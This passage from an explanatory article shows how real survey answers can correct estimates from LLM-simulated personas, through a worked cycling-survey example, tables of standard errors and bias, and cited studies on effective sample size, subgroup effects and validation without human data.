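With full correction, y − ŷ is 1 or −1 for the 35% of people whom the model gets wrong and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.35 − 0.09² = 0.342. The variance of the estimate is 0.21 ÷ 10,000 + 0.342 ÷ 400 = 0.00088, and its square root, the standard error, is 2.96 points. The survey alone has a variance of 0.24 ÷ 400 = 0.0006 and a standard error of 2.45 points. The personas make the estimate less precise because the model's mistakes about individuals add more noise than its correct answers remove. In this example, full correction would improve on the survey alone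 only if the model were wrong about fewer than roughly 24% of people.

A smaller λ solves the problem. The best value is the covariance between the real and simulated answers, divided by the product of the simulated answers' variance and 1 + n/N. Of the 400, 18% have a yes in both columns, so the covariance is 0.18 − 0.40 × 0.31 = 0.056. The variance is 0.214 and 1 + n/N is 1.04, so λ is about 0.25.

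| Estimate | Share | Standard error | Worth this many real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas only | 30% | 0.46 points | None, because the error is bias |
| Survey only (λ = 0) | 40% | 2.45 points | 400 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 39% | 2.96 points | 274 |
| Tuned correction (λ = 0.25) | 39.75% | 2.38 points | 425 |

With the 10,000 personas, the city therefore needs about 25 fewer interviews. The estimate in the first row has by far the smallest standard error but is the least accurate, since its 95% interval of 29 to 31% is far from the true value.

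#### Why the gain is usually small

According to a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the method reduces the human sample needed to estimate an average or a share by about R², the fraction of the variation in real answers that the model's predictions explain. In the cycling example, the correlation between real and simulated answers is 0.25, so R² is about 0.06 and the required sample shrinks by about 6%. Halving the sample would require a correlation of about 0.71.

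A correlation of 0.25 is realistic. In the European study of 14,000 respondents described earlier, the two models' answers correlated at 0.26 and 0.28 with those of the people they imitated, even though the profiles listed 31 traits, far more than a census-based persona has. People also change their minds between interviews, which limits how well any method could predict their answers.

Larger studies have found similar gains. Broska and colleagues call a study that combines real and simulated participants a mixed-subjects design. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska's team added 100,000 simulated decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions. Since model answers cost little, a gain of 13% can be worth having in a large and expensive survey, but it may not justify the extra work in a small one.

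### Bias before and after correction

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested correction on three questions from American surveys: how many calories people ate in a day, whether they live better than their parents did, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The tests used four small models, all now outdated, and 100 real answers per question. The errors in the table are percentages of the true average, averaged over the three questions.

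| How the model simulated people | No correction | Full correction | Tuned λ | Gain in effective sample, tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From demographic and similar traits | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| From a description based on their past answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| After training on earlier rounds of the survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| After training on other opinion questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

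The abstract gives a range of 24 to 86% for the uncorrected error, but the 24% comes from a baseline that uses no language model. The language models did worse than that baseline on average.

Correction clearly works, but the last column shows that the simulation added little. A gain of 4% means that the corrected estimate was about as precise as one from 104 real people with no model. The error fell from 56% to 4% mainly because Krsteski and colleagues asked 100 people. On the Supreme Court question, the average tuned λ was only 0.05, so the method gave the simulation almost no weight. With full correction, the effective sample shrank by 32 to 43%, as in the cycling example.

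A correction for the whole population can also make the estimate for a subgroup worse, because it shifts everyone by the same amount. In the calorie survey, the error fell for six of the seven groups, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but rose for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. A researcher should correct each important group separately, which requires enough real people in each.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found that correcting an already good simulation with human data can make it less accurate. They took a Korean survey of beliefs about COVID-19 and used 74 of its 1,466 respondents as the human sample for the correction. Real people gave false claims an average accuracy rating of 2.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. Of the four simulators that relied on prompts alone, the worst gave 1.77, and correction moved it much closer, to 2.12. The best gave 2.02, and correction moved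 it further away, to 2.11. All four ended up at 2.11 or 2.12, probably because the 74 people rated the claims a little too high and the correction pulled every estimate towards them.

### What correction requires

Choi and colleagues also tested a model trained on the same 74 respondents used to correct it. It estimated the average rating for everyone else at 1.57, far below 2.04, and correction moved the estimate only to 1.58. A model that has memorised the sample makes almost no errors on it, so the same answers can't be used both to train the model and to correct it.

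When the number of human answers is fixed, most should be used for correction rather than training. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers between the two and found the smallest error with 200 for training and 800 for correction.

The human sample also has to be a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Rectification moves the estimate towards the respondents' answers, even if the respondents don't represent the population. If the city had recruited its 400 respondents through a cycling newsletter, and 70% of them rode every week, the corrected estimate would be close to 70%. Weighting can correct for differences in age or district, but not for a difference in enthusiasm for cycling that no trait in the data captures. Guerdan and colleagues have proposed a method for samples that don't represent the target population, but it needs a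 good model of either how people got into the sample or how they answer.

The real people and the personas must answer the same question in the same form, and their profiles must contain the same traits. The city can't use its 400 answers about current cycling to correct a simulated answer about cycling on lanes that don't exist yet, because the model's errors on the two questions may differ. To check the simulated answer, the city would need to build one lane and count the cyclists who use it.

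Correction fixes the estimate but not the individual simulated answers. If the city then asks the same personas why they don't cycle, it gets uncorrected answers from a population with too few cyclists. The formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* also become noticeably inaccurate with fewer than 20 human answers.

### When there are no human data

For a new policy or a group that no survey reaches, there may be nobody to compare the personas with. The two conditions from Ludwig and colleagues still apply. A researcher can meet the first by using a model with public training data, or by simulating events after the model's training cutoff. The second can't be checked, so the result can't have a valid confidence interval, however many personas the researcher simulates.

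The researcher can still test the simulation on the most comparable cases available. Before simulating its own bike lanes, a city could simulate five other cities that have already built them, using only information from before construction, and compare the predictions with what happened. If the simulation overstated the rise in cycling by between two and twelve points, the city should expect an error at least that large in its own simulation. This method, called heuristic validation, gives a rough idea of the error but no guarantee.

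Simulation can also help decide what to try with real people. A city with twenty designs for a cycling campaign could simulate all of them and run a trial of the three that perform best. Hullman and colleagues regard this as a lower-risk use, but warn that most real effects in social science are small and a slight bias in the model can produce many false leads. In a study by Manning and colleagues, simulations predicted the correct direction for ten of twelve effects, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller ones.

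People often want simulations of groups that are hard to survey, and every check in this procedure is hardest to carry out for those groups. Even a small sample of such a group is valuable. A random sample of 100 people has a standard error of about five percentage points on a yes-or-no question. A simulation is better than 100 interviews only if its error is smaller than that, and finding out requires asking some real people.
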